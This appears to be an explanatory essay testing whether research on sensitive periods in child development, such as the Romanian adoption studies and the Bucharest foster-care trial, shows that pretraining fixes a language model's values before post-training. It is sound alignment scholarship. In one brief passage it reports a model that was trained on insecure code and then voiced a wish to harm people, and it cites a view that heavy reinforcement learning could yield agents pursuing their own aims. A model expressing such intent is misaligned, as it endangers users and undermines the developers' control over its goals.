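# Sensitive periods in social and emotional development as evidence on when values become fixed

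## The question and the argument to be tested

The University of Southampton's *Deprivation in early childhood can affect mental health in adulthood* reports that people who had spent more than six months of their childhood in Romanian institutions still had higher rates of social problems in their early twenties, after more than twenty years with supportive adoptive families in Britain. Some people infer from such findings that values also form in the first years of life, and that later reward and punishment do little to change them. People now make the same inference about language models, which learn from an enormous body of text before their developers train them to act as assistants. If early learning fixes a child's values, perhaps the text has fixed the model's values before the developers reward it for anything.

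Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025), in *From Model Training to Model Raising*, openly compare the training they would prefer to bringing up a child. They suggest that by the time developers turn to values, "the window for deep, robust alignment may already have closed" (alignment means getting a model's aims to agree with human ones). They propose rewriting the training text so that it carries chosen values from the first word on. In a footnote, they warn against relying too heavily on human intuitions here, but add that humans are the only example anyone has of aligning a generally intelligent organism. The forum essay *Models Can't Remember Their Training, Neither Can You* starts from child psychology. It cites the bond between infant and caregiver, a critical period in early childhood, and infants who received physical care without affection and failed to thrive, and concludes that developers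 should instil a model's character much earlier than they now do.

Both proposals rely on the idea of a sensitive period, a stretch of development in which an experience has a larger or more lasting effect than the same experience at another age. Whether people have such a period for values is a separate question from whether a neural network has anything comparable, though the two are easy to confuse.

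### Attachment, social disposition and value

Attachment is a young child's bond with a particular caregiver. When hurt or frightened, the child seeks comfort and safety from that person, and psychologists call the attachment secure when the child can count on getting this comfort and safety. A social disposition is a lasting tendency in how someone behaves towards others, such as trust, wariness or helpfulness. A value is a general aim or standard that a person uses to rank options across situations. For example, honesty is a value for someone who prefers the honest option at school, at home and at the shop.

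A hypothetical six-year-old girl runs to her father when she falls, hides behind him when a neighbour speaks to her, and owns up when she has broken a cup. She is securely attached, shy and honest. Her brother is also securely attached and honest, but he talks to everyone on the bus. A classmate is just as shy and is close to his mother, but he lies whenever it will spare him trouble. Another child has been moved from one relative to the next and goes to nobody when hurt, but may still be shy and scrupulously honest.

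They could still influence each other. A secure bond may plausibly make honesty easier to learn, but support for that hypothesis has to come from evidence about honesty. Such evidence is hard to get because a single act seldom reveals a value. The shy girl may keep quiet about the cup because she dreads speaking up, and a helpful boy may want praise. An observer has to watch what a child chooses when the options conflict, in several settings.

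The difference between a social disposition and a value matters when interpreting the adoption research. Rodriguez-Perez, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Childhood post-adoption experiences and the long-term trajectories of deprivation-specific neurodevelopmental problems*, rated what psychologists call disinhibited social engagement from parents' answers to questions about overfriendliness, intrusiveness and unawareness of social boundaries. That is a social disposition, and a young man who is too familiar with strangers may or may not care about telling them the truth.

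The same distinction applies at least partly to language models, although they have nothing that plainly corresponds to attachment. A habit of flattering users resembles a social disposition, whereas a model that ranks approval above truth in medical questions, book reviews and computer code alike has a value in the sense used here. For a model, a value is a pattern in what it chooses, whether or not it feels anything.

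### Pretraining and post-training

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights that turn text into a prediction of what comes next. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, developers run billions or trillions of examples through the network, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and adjust the weights to improve its predictions. The resulting base model can continue almost any document but has no settled role. Some developers end pretraining with midtraining, a phase on selected data. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant. In fine-tuning, developers train the network further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, often conversations with the kind of answer they want. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and training makes rewarded answers more likely and penalised answers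 less likely. The reward may come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a sum is correct. Post-training normally adjusts the same weights that pretraining set, so nothing in the procedure prevents it from changing what the model learned earlier.

### The argument

The inference from deprived children to language models needs four premises.

1. Early experience shapes some social and emotional traits during limited windows of development, and the effect lasts.
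2. Early experience shapes values in the same way.
3. What early experience has shaped resists later reinforcement, that is, the rewards, penalties or changed surroundings that act on a disposition after it has formed.
4. The cause of that resistance is one that a pretrained network shares.

Conclusion: late reinforcement learning leaves the values that a model learned in pretraining largely in place.

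Premise 1 claims both a lasting effect and a window, and evidence for the effect does not by itself establish the window. The Romanian children entered the institutions at different ages and stayed for different lengths of time, so, as the University of Southampton acknowledges, the researchers could not determine whether deprivation does more harm at one age than at another. The sections "What counts as a sensitive period and how one is shown" and "What early deprivation did to the children of Romanian institutions" test this premise.

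Premise 2, the step from traits to values, is the easiest to assume without noticing. Someone could accept every finding about deprived children and still reject it. Ranking fairness above loyalty takes concepts that a two-year-old does not have, so values might form years after the deprivation ended, under quite different influences. Or they might grow out of the child's earliest relationships, in which case whatever affected those relationships would also affect the values. The sections "Whether the deprivation studies measured values" and "When values form and how stable they become" cover this step.

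Premise 3 concerns resistance to change, which is more than persistence. If a man holds the same opinions at sixty as he did at twenty, in a village where everybody shares them, his opinions have lasted, but they haven't been shown to resist change because nobody has challenged them. Adoption into a good family is a pressure to change, but a more diffuse one than treatment aimed at a particular difficulty. Rodriguez-Perez and colleagues found that adoptees who had received psychological therapy or special educational support in childhood tended to improve more. They call the problems "tractable to a degree", but acknowledge that an observational study cannot establish the cause. "Whether later experience can change what was set early" tests this premise.

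Without premise 4, the argument would apply only to children. The premise is difficult because early learning could resist change for several reasons, and a network need not share them all. Plasticity is how much a given amount of new experience changes a learner at a given point in its development, and brains may lose it as they mature. If a biological process like this explains the resistance, there is no obvious reason to expect the same resistance in a network. Brains and networks are more likely to share entrenchment, in which later learning has built on earlier learning, so that changing the earlier learning would disturb a great deal else, even though the learner can still learn as well as ever. *Models Can't Remember Their Training, Neither Can You* relies on something close to this when it argues that the earlier a character is in place, the more of the subsequent training passes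 through it.

Two further reasons come from how models are trained and don't depend on evidence about children. Tice and colleagues observe in *Alignment Pretraining* that pretraining typically uses most of the computing effort and supplies most of the information a model receives, so tendencies picked up there may be hard to overwrite. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, explains that reinforcement learning works by trial and error. The model tries behaviours that earlier training made likely until one earns reward, so behaviours that pretraining made very unlikely may never be tried and rewarded. The sections "Why learners become harder to change" and "Whether childhood is a fair comparison for pretraining" together test premise 4.

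The phrase "in place" makes the conclusion ambiguous too. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a network learns to simulate many real and fictional characters in pretraining, and that post-training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. They discuss experiments in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code and then found it expressing a wish to harm people. On their account, pretraining had already supplied malicious characters, the sort who would slip flaws into someone's code, and training on insecure code moved the Assistant towards them.

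In that case, the stock of characters from pretraining survived late training, but the choices that a user would meet changed for the worse. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) supports the claim that the stock survives. It reports that networks distinguish between five kinds of moral concern after pretraining alone, and that post-training selectively rewires these distinctions but does not create them. But a network can represent a moral distinction and give it no weight. Since a value is a standard for ranking options, the conclusion about values should be about how the model ranks them.

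Researchers can test this directly by pretraining models on different material, giving them identical post-training, and seeing whether they still choose differently. Tice and colleagues did this in *Alignment Pretraining* and found that the differences shrank but did not disappear. However, their post-training did not include reinforcement learning, which is the kind of late training the argument's conclusion is about. Evidence of this type is covered in "Experiments on when values enter a language model".

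### The contrary reading

If premises 2 and 3 are wrong about people, the comparison with childhood supports the opposite prediction.

- A. People go on learning from reward throughout their lives, and new surroundings can rewrite values that they acquired as children.
- B. A pretrained network remains open to change in the same way.
- C. Developers apply late training heavily enough to exploit that openness.

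Conclusion: heavy late training can erode the values that pretraining gave.

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who writes about brains and AI safety, defends a view close to A in *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*. He contrasts two accounts of how people learn. In "RL learn-then-get-stuck" (RL stands for reinforcement learning), children pick up patterns of thought and behaviour and keep them for life, whatever happens. In "RL with continuous learning", people keep drifting towards whatever their own inner sense of reward favours in their present company, which is first their parents, then friends, then adult society. Byrnes thinks the second account is mostly right. He argues that the effects of parenting style fade once children grow up, and that whole societies change their minds, as Americans did about gay marriage. The mechanism he proposes is that, over a long life, people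 move house, change jobs and fall in love, and so try ways of living that their childhood had hidden from them or made unattractive.

The evidence from opinion is weaker than it first appears, since a country's opinions can shift partly because younger people replace older ones. Byrnes grants that childhood accents and some childhood phobias persist. More importantly, he sets aside cases of flagrant abuse and neglect, and the Romanian institutions were such a case. His account and the adoptee findings can therefore both be correct, since extreme deprivation may have lasting effects while the ordinary range of upbringings has few. "Whether later experience can change what was set early" bears on A as much as on premise 3.

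For B, the answer may depend on the amount of late training. Hubinger argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that relatively small amounts of reinforcement learning only bring out a character the base model already contains, and that current models are still largely in that regime. He expects that enough reinforcement learning on tasks that require pursuing goals in the world over long periods would create coherent agents with their own aims. Marks and colleagues likewise expect that a massive increase in post-training could make models less like the characters learned in pretraining, but they had not noticed this happening during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

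How much late training to do is partly an economic question, and the share that goes to reinforcement learning may well rise. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimates how best to divide a fixed computing budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning's best share rose from about 20% for models with 50 million parameters (weights) to about 28% for models with 680 million. These models are tiny by current standards, and the best split still gave most of the budget to pretraining, but the upward trend favours C.

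The kind of training matters as well as the amount. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) reports that post-training for helpfulness degraded the compassion for animals that midtraining had instilled, whereas post-training on coding preserved it. Late training may therefore erode a value only when it rewards something that competes with that value. If so, neither conclusion holds for values in general, and "late training" is too broad a description of the cause.

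Both readings also depend on networks resembling people. Anthropic's constitution for Claude compares shaping the model to raising a child "in some ways", but adds that Anthropic has much greater influence over Claude than a parent has over a child. If the resemblance fails where it matters, neither the persistence of early harm in adoptees nor the adaptability of adults is evidence about what reinforcement learning does to a model, and only the direct experiments remain. "Whether childhood is a fair comparison for pretraining" therefore tests B together with premise 4, and "What the evidence supports about early values and late training" weighs the two conclusions.

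## What counts as a sensitive period and how one is shown

The window in premise 1 is harder to show than the lasting effect. Losing a leg at age three has a lasting effect, but that isn't evidence of a sensitive period, because losing a leg at thirty is just as permanent. To show a window, researchers have to compare the same experience at different ages and find that its effect differs.

### Sensitive and critical periods

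A critical period is the strict case of a sensitive period. After it closes, the relevant experience can no longer produce its effect, and later experience can no longer undo an effect already produced. *Sensitive Periods in the Development of the Brain and Behavior* (Knudsen, 2004) makes nearly the same distinction, and Knudsen's work on barn owls provides an example of a sensitive period that is not critical. A circuit in the owl's midbrain learns which sounds come from which places. If an experimenter distorts a young owl's hearing or vision, the circuit develops a badly skewed map of those places. Restoring normal hearing and vision after the juvenile period can still bring back a normal map if the owl lives in rich enough surroundings.

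That proviso matters because older owls in individual cages hardly changed. An experimenter who tested only caged owls would have concluded that the period was critical. Knudsen gives a similar example from songbirds, which stop learning songs from a tape recorder at an age when they can still learn them from a live bird that interacts with them. Calling an effect "irreversible" therefore means only that the methods tried so far have not reversed it, and the failure of a weak method is little evidence that a stronger one would also fail.

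A complex ability may also have several sensitive periods, or sensitive periods for only some of its parts. Knudsen thinks it is far too simple to speak of a critical period for language, because the circuits that analyse speech sounds pass through sensitive periods while those that handle meaning stay fully plastic throughout life. He expects social development to be similarly mixed. *An evolutionary model of sensitive periods when the reliability of cues varies* notes that when children move from harsh to supportive conditions, their cognitive and emotional systems adjust at different rates. If social development is mixed in this way, a finding about friendliness towards strangers would be weak evidence about the timing of anything else.

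Knudsen adds that behaviour can recover while an early circuit stays altered, because later circuits compensate or another pathway does the same job. Children who never develop stereoscopic vision, for example, may still judge depth very well from other cues. He concludes that behavioural tests underestimate critical periods. This matters less for the argument about values, which concerns how someone chooses, regardless of any trace left in the brain.

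### Expected and individual experience

*Experience and Brain Development* (Greenough, Black and Wallace, 1987) proposed sorting early learning by the kind of information it stores. Some experiences, such as seeing patterned light, have reached nearly every young member of a species throughout its evolution. Greenough and colleagues call the storage of information from these experiences "experience-expectant". The brain first produces more connections between nerve cells than it will keep, and activity then determines which ones survive. Genes need to supply only a rough wiring plan, and the finished system can be more precise than genes alone could make it. However, an animal that misses the experience may never fully make up for it.

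Other information, such as where food is or what the neighbours are like, differs from one individual to the next, so no species could evolve to receive it at a fixed age. Greenough and colleagues call its storage "experience-dependent" and suggest that the brain forms new connections in response to the events themselves. Rats that grew up in large cages with companions and a changing supply of objects had 20 to 25% more connections per nerve cell in the upper visual cortex than rats kept alone. In young adult rats, about 25 days of training on changing mazes also made two types of nerve cell in the visual cortex grow more of the branches that receive connections.

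Having any caregiver seems to belong in the same class of experience as seeing patterned light. Knudsen lists early positive interaction with a primary caregiver among the experiences that normal social development requires. *How Early Experience Shapes Human Development*, a review of research on psychosocial deprivation, says that forming a secure attachment "seems to reflect a sensitive period". What a particular family praises or forbids looks more like information specific to the individual, the class in which Greenough and colleagues put an animal's social system and the roles of specific individuals. If the classification carries over to people, it counts against premise 2, because growing up without any caregiver could do lasting harm in early childhood while the content of a person's values remained open to learning at any age. This is only a presumption, though, since Greenough and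 colleagues drew mostly on rats, cats and monkeys, did not study values, and thought the two processes probably overlap.

### Closing one eye

The clearest evidence for a sensitive period comes from experiments that David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel began in the early 1960s. They sewed one of a kitten's eyes shut, which let in some light but no shapes. After three months, the kitten was blind in that eye. Most cells in its primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to process sight, responded only to the other eye. Adult cats showed no such change, even after long closures. In *The period of susceptibility to the physiological effects of unilateral eye closure*, Hubel and Wiesel (1970) found that kittens became susceptible to eye closure quite suddenly, near the start of the fourth week of life.

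The monkey experiments separate the effect of age from that of the amount of deprivation. In his Nobel lecture, *The Postnatal Development of the Visual Cortex and the Influence of Environment*, Wiesel (1981) describes a monkey whose right eye stayed shut for 18 months from the age of two weeks. Afterwards, the great majority of its cortical cells responded only to the left eye. Another monkey had one eye shut for 18 months from the age of six years, and its cortex showed no obvious difference from normal. Since both monkeys underwent equal deprivation, the amount cannot explain the different outcomes. The lecture illustrates each age with a single animal, but the contrast is stark and other laboratories confirmed the general pattern.

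Wiesel also varied how long the eye was kept closed. Before six weeks of age, a few days of closure caused a substantial shift towards the other eye. Over the following months, a marked shift took several weeks of closure, and in the second year any shift took months. The length of closure needed to produce an effect thus measures a gradual decline in sensitivity. Wiesel called the whole span "the critical period", although sensitivity was slowly declining for most of it.

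Reversal also became harder with age. Wiesel's group opened the closed eye and shut the good one, a procedure they called reverse suture. When they did this to monkeys at three or six weeks, nearly all the recorded cells switched to the eye that had been shut first. At one year it had no effect, even though the monkey then had to rely on that eye for two and a half years.

More recent experiments have reversed the effects of deprivation after the end of what looks like a critical period in the strict sense. In *Correction of amblyopia in cats and mice after the critical period* (2021), Fong, Duffy and colleagues kept one eye of each mouse shut from day 26 of life to day 47, beyond the normal end of the window. They then injected the good eye with tetrodotoxin, a toxin that silences the retina for a day or two. The cortex's responses to the deprived eye rose to the level of mice that had never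 been deprived, and stayed there for weeks. Covering the good eye for a week, as doctors do with children, also helped the mice, but the gain faded. Silencing the good eye produced lasting recovery in cats too, at ages when the usual treatment fails. According to MIT News, researchers in a study published in *Cell Reports* in November 2025 restored the response in adult mice by anaesthetising the retina of the weak eye, rather than the good one, for a couple of days.

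The mice still needed ordinary visual experience to recover, and the toxin only made that experience effective. So the connections could still change, at least in these animals, but something about the good eye's activity had prevented it. An effect can therefore last through years of contrary experience even when it can still be reversed.

### Imprinting

Within a few days of hatching, ducklings and chicks learn to recognise a parent and stay close to it, a process called imprinting. They will do the same with an animal of another species if they find one beside them instead. Knudsen calls this a critical period without qualification, and writes that once the period has ended, the preference "does not change with subsequent experience". *How Early Experience Shapes Human Development* says only that imprinting "likely represents a critical period".

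Imprinting is a harder case than eye closure because learning itself helps end the sensitive period. Knudsen explains that the period can close rapidly once the bird has met a suitable object, and that the circuit then responds selectively to that object. In chicks that have imprinted on a sound, nerve cells in the relevant part of the forebrain have about half as many spines (the small projections on which connections form) as in chicks that have not. A bird that ignores a second object on day five may therefore be too old to imprint, or it may have imprinted already. To separate these explanations, an experimenter would have to compare birds of the same age with and without exposure to an earlier object.

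A lasting preference also doesn't show that the preference is irreversible, because a duckling that follows its mother everywhere has little chance to get used to anyone else. A fair test would take the first object away and leave the bird with a second one for a long time, much as reverse suture forces an animal to use its weak eye. The findings in owls and songbirds make it rash to conclude from a brief exposure that the first preference can never change. Imprinting is therefore good evidence for an early window of rapid social learning, but weaker evidence that the result is permanent.

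### What opens and closes a window

The usual biological account of how a sensitive period begins comes from the visual cortex. When a young animal first opens its eyes, its inhibitory cells, which damp the activity of their neighbours, are still immature. The important ones here are fast-firing cells that contain a protein called parvalbumin. On this account, excitation outweighs inhibition for about a week, and what the animal sees has little effect on the wiring. Seeing gradually strengthens the inhibitory cells. Once inhibition balances excitation, the sensitive period begins, and closing an eye changes which connections survive.

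Other changes then limit plasticity. Knudsen's list includes the growth of insulation around nerve fibres, molecules that stop fibres from extending, and material outside the cells that stabilises their connections. The best-known example of such material is perineuronal nets, which are meshes of protein and sugar that form mostly around parvalbumin cells.

Experiments support the claims that inhibition opens the window and that brakes later close it. Diazepam, a sedative that strengthens inhibition, made the window open early. Transplanting immature parvalbumin cells into adult mice opened a new window about 34 days later, when the transplanted cells reached the age at which the animal's own cells had opened the first. Using an enzyme to dissolve some of the braking material outside the cells made the adult visual cortex more responsive to eye closure. But Knudsen cautions that no single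 mechanism had been shown to end a sensitive period in any circuit, and that many changes probably contribute.

Gorzek and Trachtenberg (2025), in *A Critical Look at Critical Periods*, dispute that a critical period has a distinct opening. They cite recordings in which the balance of excitation and inhibition was the same when the eyes opened as during the supposed window. In their view, seeing shapes the cortex from the first day, and inhibition consolidates the changes. A brief loss of inhibition lets the wiring change, and they think the transplanted cells may work by making such losses possible again. That leaves closure as the only defining feature of a critical period.

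Part of their case is that researchers inferred the late opening from a score that compares how strongly each eye drives the cortex. Each half of the cortex initially responds almost entirely to the eye on the opposite side. If an experimenter shuts that eye in the first week, responses to it mature fairly normally, but responses to the open eye fail to strengthen. The balance between the eyes stays much as it was, so the score shows no effect even though development has gone wrong. A sensitive period can therefore seem to open late because the chosen measure misses early damage, and the same could happen with a questionnaire about children.

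Experience also affects when a sensitive period ends. Greenough and colleagues describe kittens reared in darkness for six, eight or ten months that were still highly sensitive to the closing of one eye, whereas kittens reared in the light show almost no effect if the eye is first closed after three or four months. Birds that hear no song also remain able to learn one for longer. Severe deprivation may therefore prolong a sensitive period, and a child's age in months may be a poor guide to how much the child can still change. But Knudsen reports that these periods eventually end anyway, and a bird that has heard no song throughout the period sings abnormally as an adult.

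Researchers disagree about why sensitive periods end, which bears on premise 4. *The Role of GABAergic Inhibition in Ocular Dominance Plasticity* describes sensitive periods as actively regulated, with specific molecular mechanisms that start and end them, and not simply the result of a brain region becoming well tuned. Thomas and Johnson, in *New Advances in Understanding Sensitive Periods in Brain Development*, find several mechanisms but conclude that many sensitive periods may follow from the basic processes by which the brain develops its functions after birth. If some sensitive periods end because of learning itself, a network might have them too.

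### Social reward learning in mice

Vision is very different from social behaviour. The closest laboratory evidence comes from a group at Johns Hopkins University that tests how readily mice learn to like a place where they have had company. A mouse lives with companions on one kind of bedding and alone on another. It then chooses between the two with no other mouse present. If it now spends more time on the bedding from its time with companions, it has learned from social reward.

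*The Psychedelic Future of Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Treatment* summarises the group's first study, published in 2019. Mice learned most readily in adolescence and less readily in adulthood. The drug MDMA (ecstasy) restored the learning in adults that received it among other mice, but not in adults that received it in isolation. The proposed mechanism involves oxytocin, a hormone involved in social bonding, which weakens certain connections in a reward centre of the brain in young mice. That response fades with age, and MDMA brought it back.

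In *Psychedelics reopen the social reward learning critical period*, Nardou, Sawyer and colleagues (2023) tested other drugs by giving adult male mice a single dose at 96 days of age and running the bedding test two days later. Mice given psilocybin, LSD, ketamine or ibogaine came to prefer the social bedding, but mice given salt water did not. The effect of ketamine was gone within a week, while psilocybin's lasted two weeks, LSD's three and ibogaine's at least four. Cocaine did not reopen learning in the earlier study or restore the response to oxytocin in this one, so a drug does not reopen the period just by being rewarding. The psychedelics also changed the activity of genes connected with the material outside cells, which fits the idea of molecular brakes.

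Nardou and colleagues defined the open and closed states by fitting an age curve to their earlier data. Age has a clear average effect in those data but accounts for only about 11% of the variation between mice, a weaker relationship than the phrase "critical period" suggests. Many adults must have scored like adolescents, and vice versa. The researchers also counted a treated group as different from the closed state at a significance threshold of 0.1 rather than the usual 0.05. Two later results, for psilocybin after one week and ibogaine after four, depend on this looser threshold. But both groups showed a clear preference when the researchers compared each mouse's choices before and after training, so the main finding does not depend on the curve.

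The design of these experiments limits their support for premise 1. They show that adolescent mice learn more than adults from the same short spell of company, which makes adolescence a sensitive period for this kind of learning. The experiments don't establish whether what a mouse learned in adolescence lasts into old age or resists later learning. The timing also doesn't support a special role for infancy, since the peak comes well after weaning. The mice acquire a liking for a type of bedding, which is neither a social disposition nor a value. Although this window is called critical, it isn't critical in the strict sense, because drugs reopened the learning.

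### Separating age from dose

Wiesel could shut an animal's eye at any age and for as long as he chose. Researchers can't control children's deprivation in this way, so they have to rely on whatever differences in timing and length already exist. Suppose that every child in a group entered an institution at birth. A child who left at 6 months had 6 months of deprivation, and one who left at 24 months had 24. Each child's age at leaving equals the length of their deprivation, so no statistical adjustment can separate the effects of the two.

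If the children who left at 6 months go on to do as well as anyone, while those who left at 12 or 24 months have lasting difficulties, at least two explanations are possible. Children may be able to withstand about half a year of deprivation at any age, but not much more. Or deprivation may do no lasting harm in the first six months of life and start to do harm after that, perhaps because children are then forming attachments. Both explanations predict these results, so studying more children who entered at birth would not help to choose between them.

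A group of children who entered families later would help. The table shows how long children in four hypothetical groups have lived with a family by their sixth birthday.

| Age during deprivation | Length of deprivation | Time with a family after leaving, by age 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 6 months | 6 months | 5½ years |
| 0 to 12 months | 12 months | 5 years |
| 0 to 24 months | 24 months | 4 years |
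| 12 to 24 months | 12 months | 4 years |

Children deprived from 0 to 12 months and children deprived from 12 to 24 months experience the same amount of deprivation at different ages. If only the amount matters, the two groups should end up alike. If deprivation harms children only after the first six months, the later group should do worse, because their whole year fell within the harmful period. If the first months of life matter most, the earlier group should do worse.

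Recovery time complicates even this comparison. At their sixth birthday, the children deprived from birth have had five years to recover and the others only four. Researchers could test the second group a year later, but age would then differ between the groups, so they can't match dose, recovery time and age at testing all at once. They can instead test the children repeatedly, compare them each time with family-raised children of the same age, and see whether the gap between the groups closes. A gap that remains twenty years later is unlikely to come from a one-year difference in recovery time.

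Dose can confound laboratory studies of recovery too. Movshon (1976), in *Reversal of the Physiological Effects of Monocular Deprivation*, kept one eye of each of 23 kittens shut until the age of four, five, six or seven weeks, then opened it and shut the other. The later he made the switch, the more slowly the cortex shifted to the newly opened eye, and with further delay the shift was also less complete. But the kittens switched later had also been deprived for longer. As a partial check, Movshon examined three other kittens after different periods of deprivation, without reversal, and found that the deprived eye influenced very few cells in all of them. The reversed kittens therefore seem to have started recovery from a similarly low point, which makes age the likelier reason for the difference. A study of children would need comparable measurements from the day each child left the institution.

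Children who stay longest in an institution may already have been doing worse, because adoptive parents may choose the healthier or more responsive babies. Children who enter late may also differ from those who enter at birth. A child who arrives at twelve months may have lost a parent or come from a violent home, and has in any case been separated from a caregiver, which a child institutionalised at birth has not experienced in the same way. A good first year might also protect the child, as a little normal vision protects a kitten against later deprivation. Choosing at random which children leave would prevent selection by adoptive parents from biasing the comparison, because those who left and those who stayed would then be alike on average. It would not by itself settle the question of timing unless the age at which each child left was also randomised.

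## What early deprivation did to the children of Romanian institutions

In the Bucharest Early Intervention Project, researchers randomly assigned children living in institutions to foster care or continued institutional care, but they did not randomize the age at which children left. The project is still the only randomized comparison of the two kinds of care. A second study followed children whom British families adopted from Romania after Nicolae Ceaușescu's government fell in 1989. It had no random assignment, but the children had suffered worse conditions, and some were older when they joined a family. Both studies concern institutional deprivation, which means growing up in an institution with too little individual care, stimulation and affection.

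### The Bucharest trial

The researchers screened 187 children under 31 months of age in six institutions and excluded 51 with serious medical conditions, such as genetic syndromes. That left 136 children whose parents had abandoned them at birth or soon after. After testing every child, the team drew names from a hat to assign them to two groups. Foster families took 68 children, and the other 68 received "care as usual", which at first meant staying in the institution. The foster children were almost 23 months old on average when they moved, with ages ranging from nearly seven months to 33 months.

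Foster care hardly existed in the city, so the researchers recruited 56 families. Social workers supported the foster parents and encouraged them to treat the child as family. Bos, Zeanah and colleagues (2011) explain in *Psychiatric Outcomes in Young Children with a History of Institutionalization* how the team justified leaving half the children in institutions. Romania had banned most international adoption, so those children had few other ways out. The team also promised that no foster child would return to an institution, and that it would never obstruct officials who wanted to move a child to a family.

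The promise not to obstruct officials changed what the trial was comparing. Some children in the usual-care group went back to their parents, and others went to adoptive families or to the foster care that the government later set up. By age 18, all but 13 had moved into family care, and more than half of the foster children had left their first foster family. The researchers still count every child in the group assigned by the draw, a method called intention to treat, which keeps the groups comparable. But the later results mostly compare children who received good family care early with children who received family care of some kind later. These later results probably understate the harm of spending a whole childhood in an institution.

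### Attachment and the 24-month line

The team measured attachment with the Strange Situation, in which a caregiver briefly leaves a young child and then returns, with a stranger present for part of the time. Observers judge from the child's behaviour whether he or she uses the caregiver as a source of safety. For the tests in the institutions, staff named each child's favourite caregiver, or someone who knew the child well if there was no favourite.

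Before the draw, only 19% of the institutionalised children were securely attached, compared with 74% of children the same age living with their families in Bucharest. Many of the others had not formed enough of an attachment to be called insecure in the ordinary sense. *The Effects of Psychosocial Deprivation on Attachment* (Fox, Nelson and Zeanah, 2017) reports that observers saw fully formed attachment behaviour in every family-raised child but in just 3% of the institutionalised children. Attachment researchers had assumed that an infant would attach to some adult, even an abusive one, but these children seemed to have had no adult available for long enough.

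At 42 months, 49% of the foster group were securely attached, compared with 18% of the usual-care group and 65% of the family-raised children. Because the first two groups were assigned at random, foster care probably caused the difference between them. Many children who had shown almost no attachment at nearly two years old could therefore still become securely attached.

Fox and colleagues also found that foster children placed before 24 months were significantly more likely to be secure than those placed later, and concluded that "timing is critical". But 24 months is close to the middle of the range of placement ages, and in their work on attachment disorders the researchers divided the group there because it was the median. Comparing an earlier half with a later half can show that earlier placement is better, but not that anything changes suddenly at the dividing line, because a slow,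 steady decline would give the same result.

For other outcomes, the cutoff was at a different age or disappeared as the children grew older. When the children were eight, teachers rated the social skills of those placed before 20 months as highly as those of family-raised children, and rated children placed later less well. At the same age, children placed before 24 months were more likely to show normal electrical activity in the brain, but by 12 the age of placement no longer made a detectable difference. *Attachment Styles in Children Living in Alternative Care*, a systematic review, notes that most studies that found no effect of placement age covered an age range of less than 24 months. In one of them, infants had joined foster families between 6.5 and 19 months of age, and those placed later were no less securely attached. This could mean that the chances of secure attachment decline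 only towards the end of the second year, or equally that they decline too gradually to detect over such a narrow range of ages.

Foster children's age at placement depended largely on their age when the study began, which prevented foster parents from taking the most appealing children first. But the children placed later had also been deprived for longer, had gone longer without a relative or adoptive family coming forward, and had less time to recover before the test. At 42 months, some children had lived with their foster family for over two years and others for only about one.

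### Withdrawn and overfriendly children

Psychologists distinguish two disorders that follow severe early neglect. In reactive attachment disorder, a child is withdrawn, prefers no particular adult, rarely seeks comfort and hardly responds to it. In disinhibited social engagement disorder, the clinical form of overfriendliness, a child shows no reserve with strangers, doesn't check back with a caregiver in unfamiliar places, and will go off with someone they have never met. Older papers treat the two as types of one disorder.

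In Bucharest, foster care quickly reduced withdrawn behaviour. Bos and colleagues report that by 30 months of age, after an average of eight months with their families, the foster children showed no more signs of it than family-raised children did. Whether a child had moved before or after 24 months made no difference. Overfriendliness declined less. At 54 months, the researchers checked the caregivers' reports by sending a stranger to the door, who said, "Come with me. I have something to show you." Most of the children in the usual-care group went with the stranger, almost none of the family-raised children did, and the foster children fell in between. The test avoids a possible bias in the reports, since foster parents may describe a child more kindly than institution staff do.

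In *Signs of reactive attachment disorder and disinhibited social engagement disorder*, Humphreys, Nelson and colleagues (2017) interviewed the caregivers again when the children were 12. The table gives the average scores. Higher scores mean more signs of the disorder.

| Group | Withdrawn behaviour (0 to 24) | Disinhibited behaviour (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Usual care | 4.28 | 1.81 |
| Foster care | 1.75 | 0.92 |
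| Never in an institution | 0.47 | 0.14 |

Eight years after the trial formally ended, foster care had roughly halved both kinds of behaviour. The paper gives a p-value of .091 for disinhibited behaviour, which would not be significant by the usual standard. This is probably a misprint, because the test statistic beside it corresponds to about .009. The early success with withdrawn children was less complete at 12, when the foster group's average was again higher than that of children who had never lived in an institution, although all three groups averaged near the bottom of the scale.

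The effects of placement age were inconsistent. Children placed before 24 months had shown fewer signs of overfriendliness at 30 and 54 months, but not at 42 months or eight years, and Humphreys and colleagues found no association at age 12. Placement age had shown no earlier effect on withdrawn behaviour. At 12, the children placed later had somewhat higher scores for it, but the difference fell just short of significance. A sharp sensitive period should produce a more regular pattern.

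Time spent in an institution after early childhood may also have added to the harm. Humphreys and colleagues studied all the children who had ever lived in an institution. Those who had spent a larger share of their lives in one by age 12 tended to show more signs of both disorders, even after the researchers allowed for the share by 54 months. This comparison wasn't randomised, and a few children had entered group care because of serious behaviour problems, so part of the link could come from children's problems leading to more time in institutions.

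### What lasted into adolescence

Papers on a single trial can give an incomplete picture because each covers different outcomes and ages. In 2023, the project's researchers pooled 7,088 observations of 130 of the children, made between the ages of 30 months and 18 years. The data covered IQ, physical growth, brain activity and five kinds of psychological problem. They put all the scores on a common scale and estimated the average effect of assignment to foster care.

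Foster care had its largest effects on IQ and the two attachment disorders, about a third to three-fifths of a standard deviation. It also improved growth and reduced anxiety and depression, though by less. It reduced aggression and rule-breaking only in adolescence and had no clear overall effect on attention problems or the measure of brain activity. For most outcomes, the benefit was about as large in the late teens as at 30 months.

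Foster children placed at a younger age did better in early childhood, particularly on IQ, but this advantage had faded by adolescence. By then, stability mattered more. Children who were still with their original foster family had fewer problems and higher scores than those who had left, although the two groups had been similar at the start of the study.

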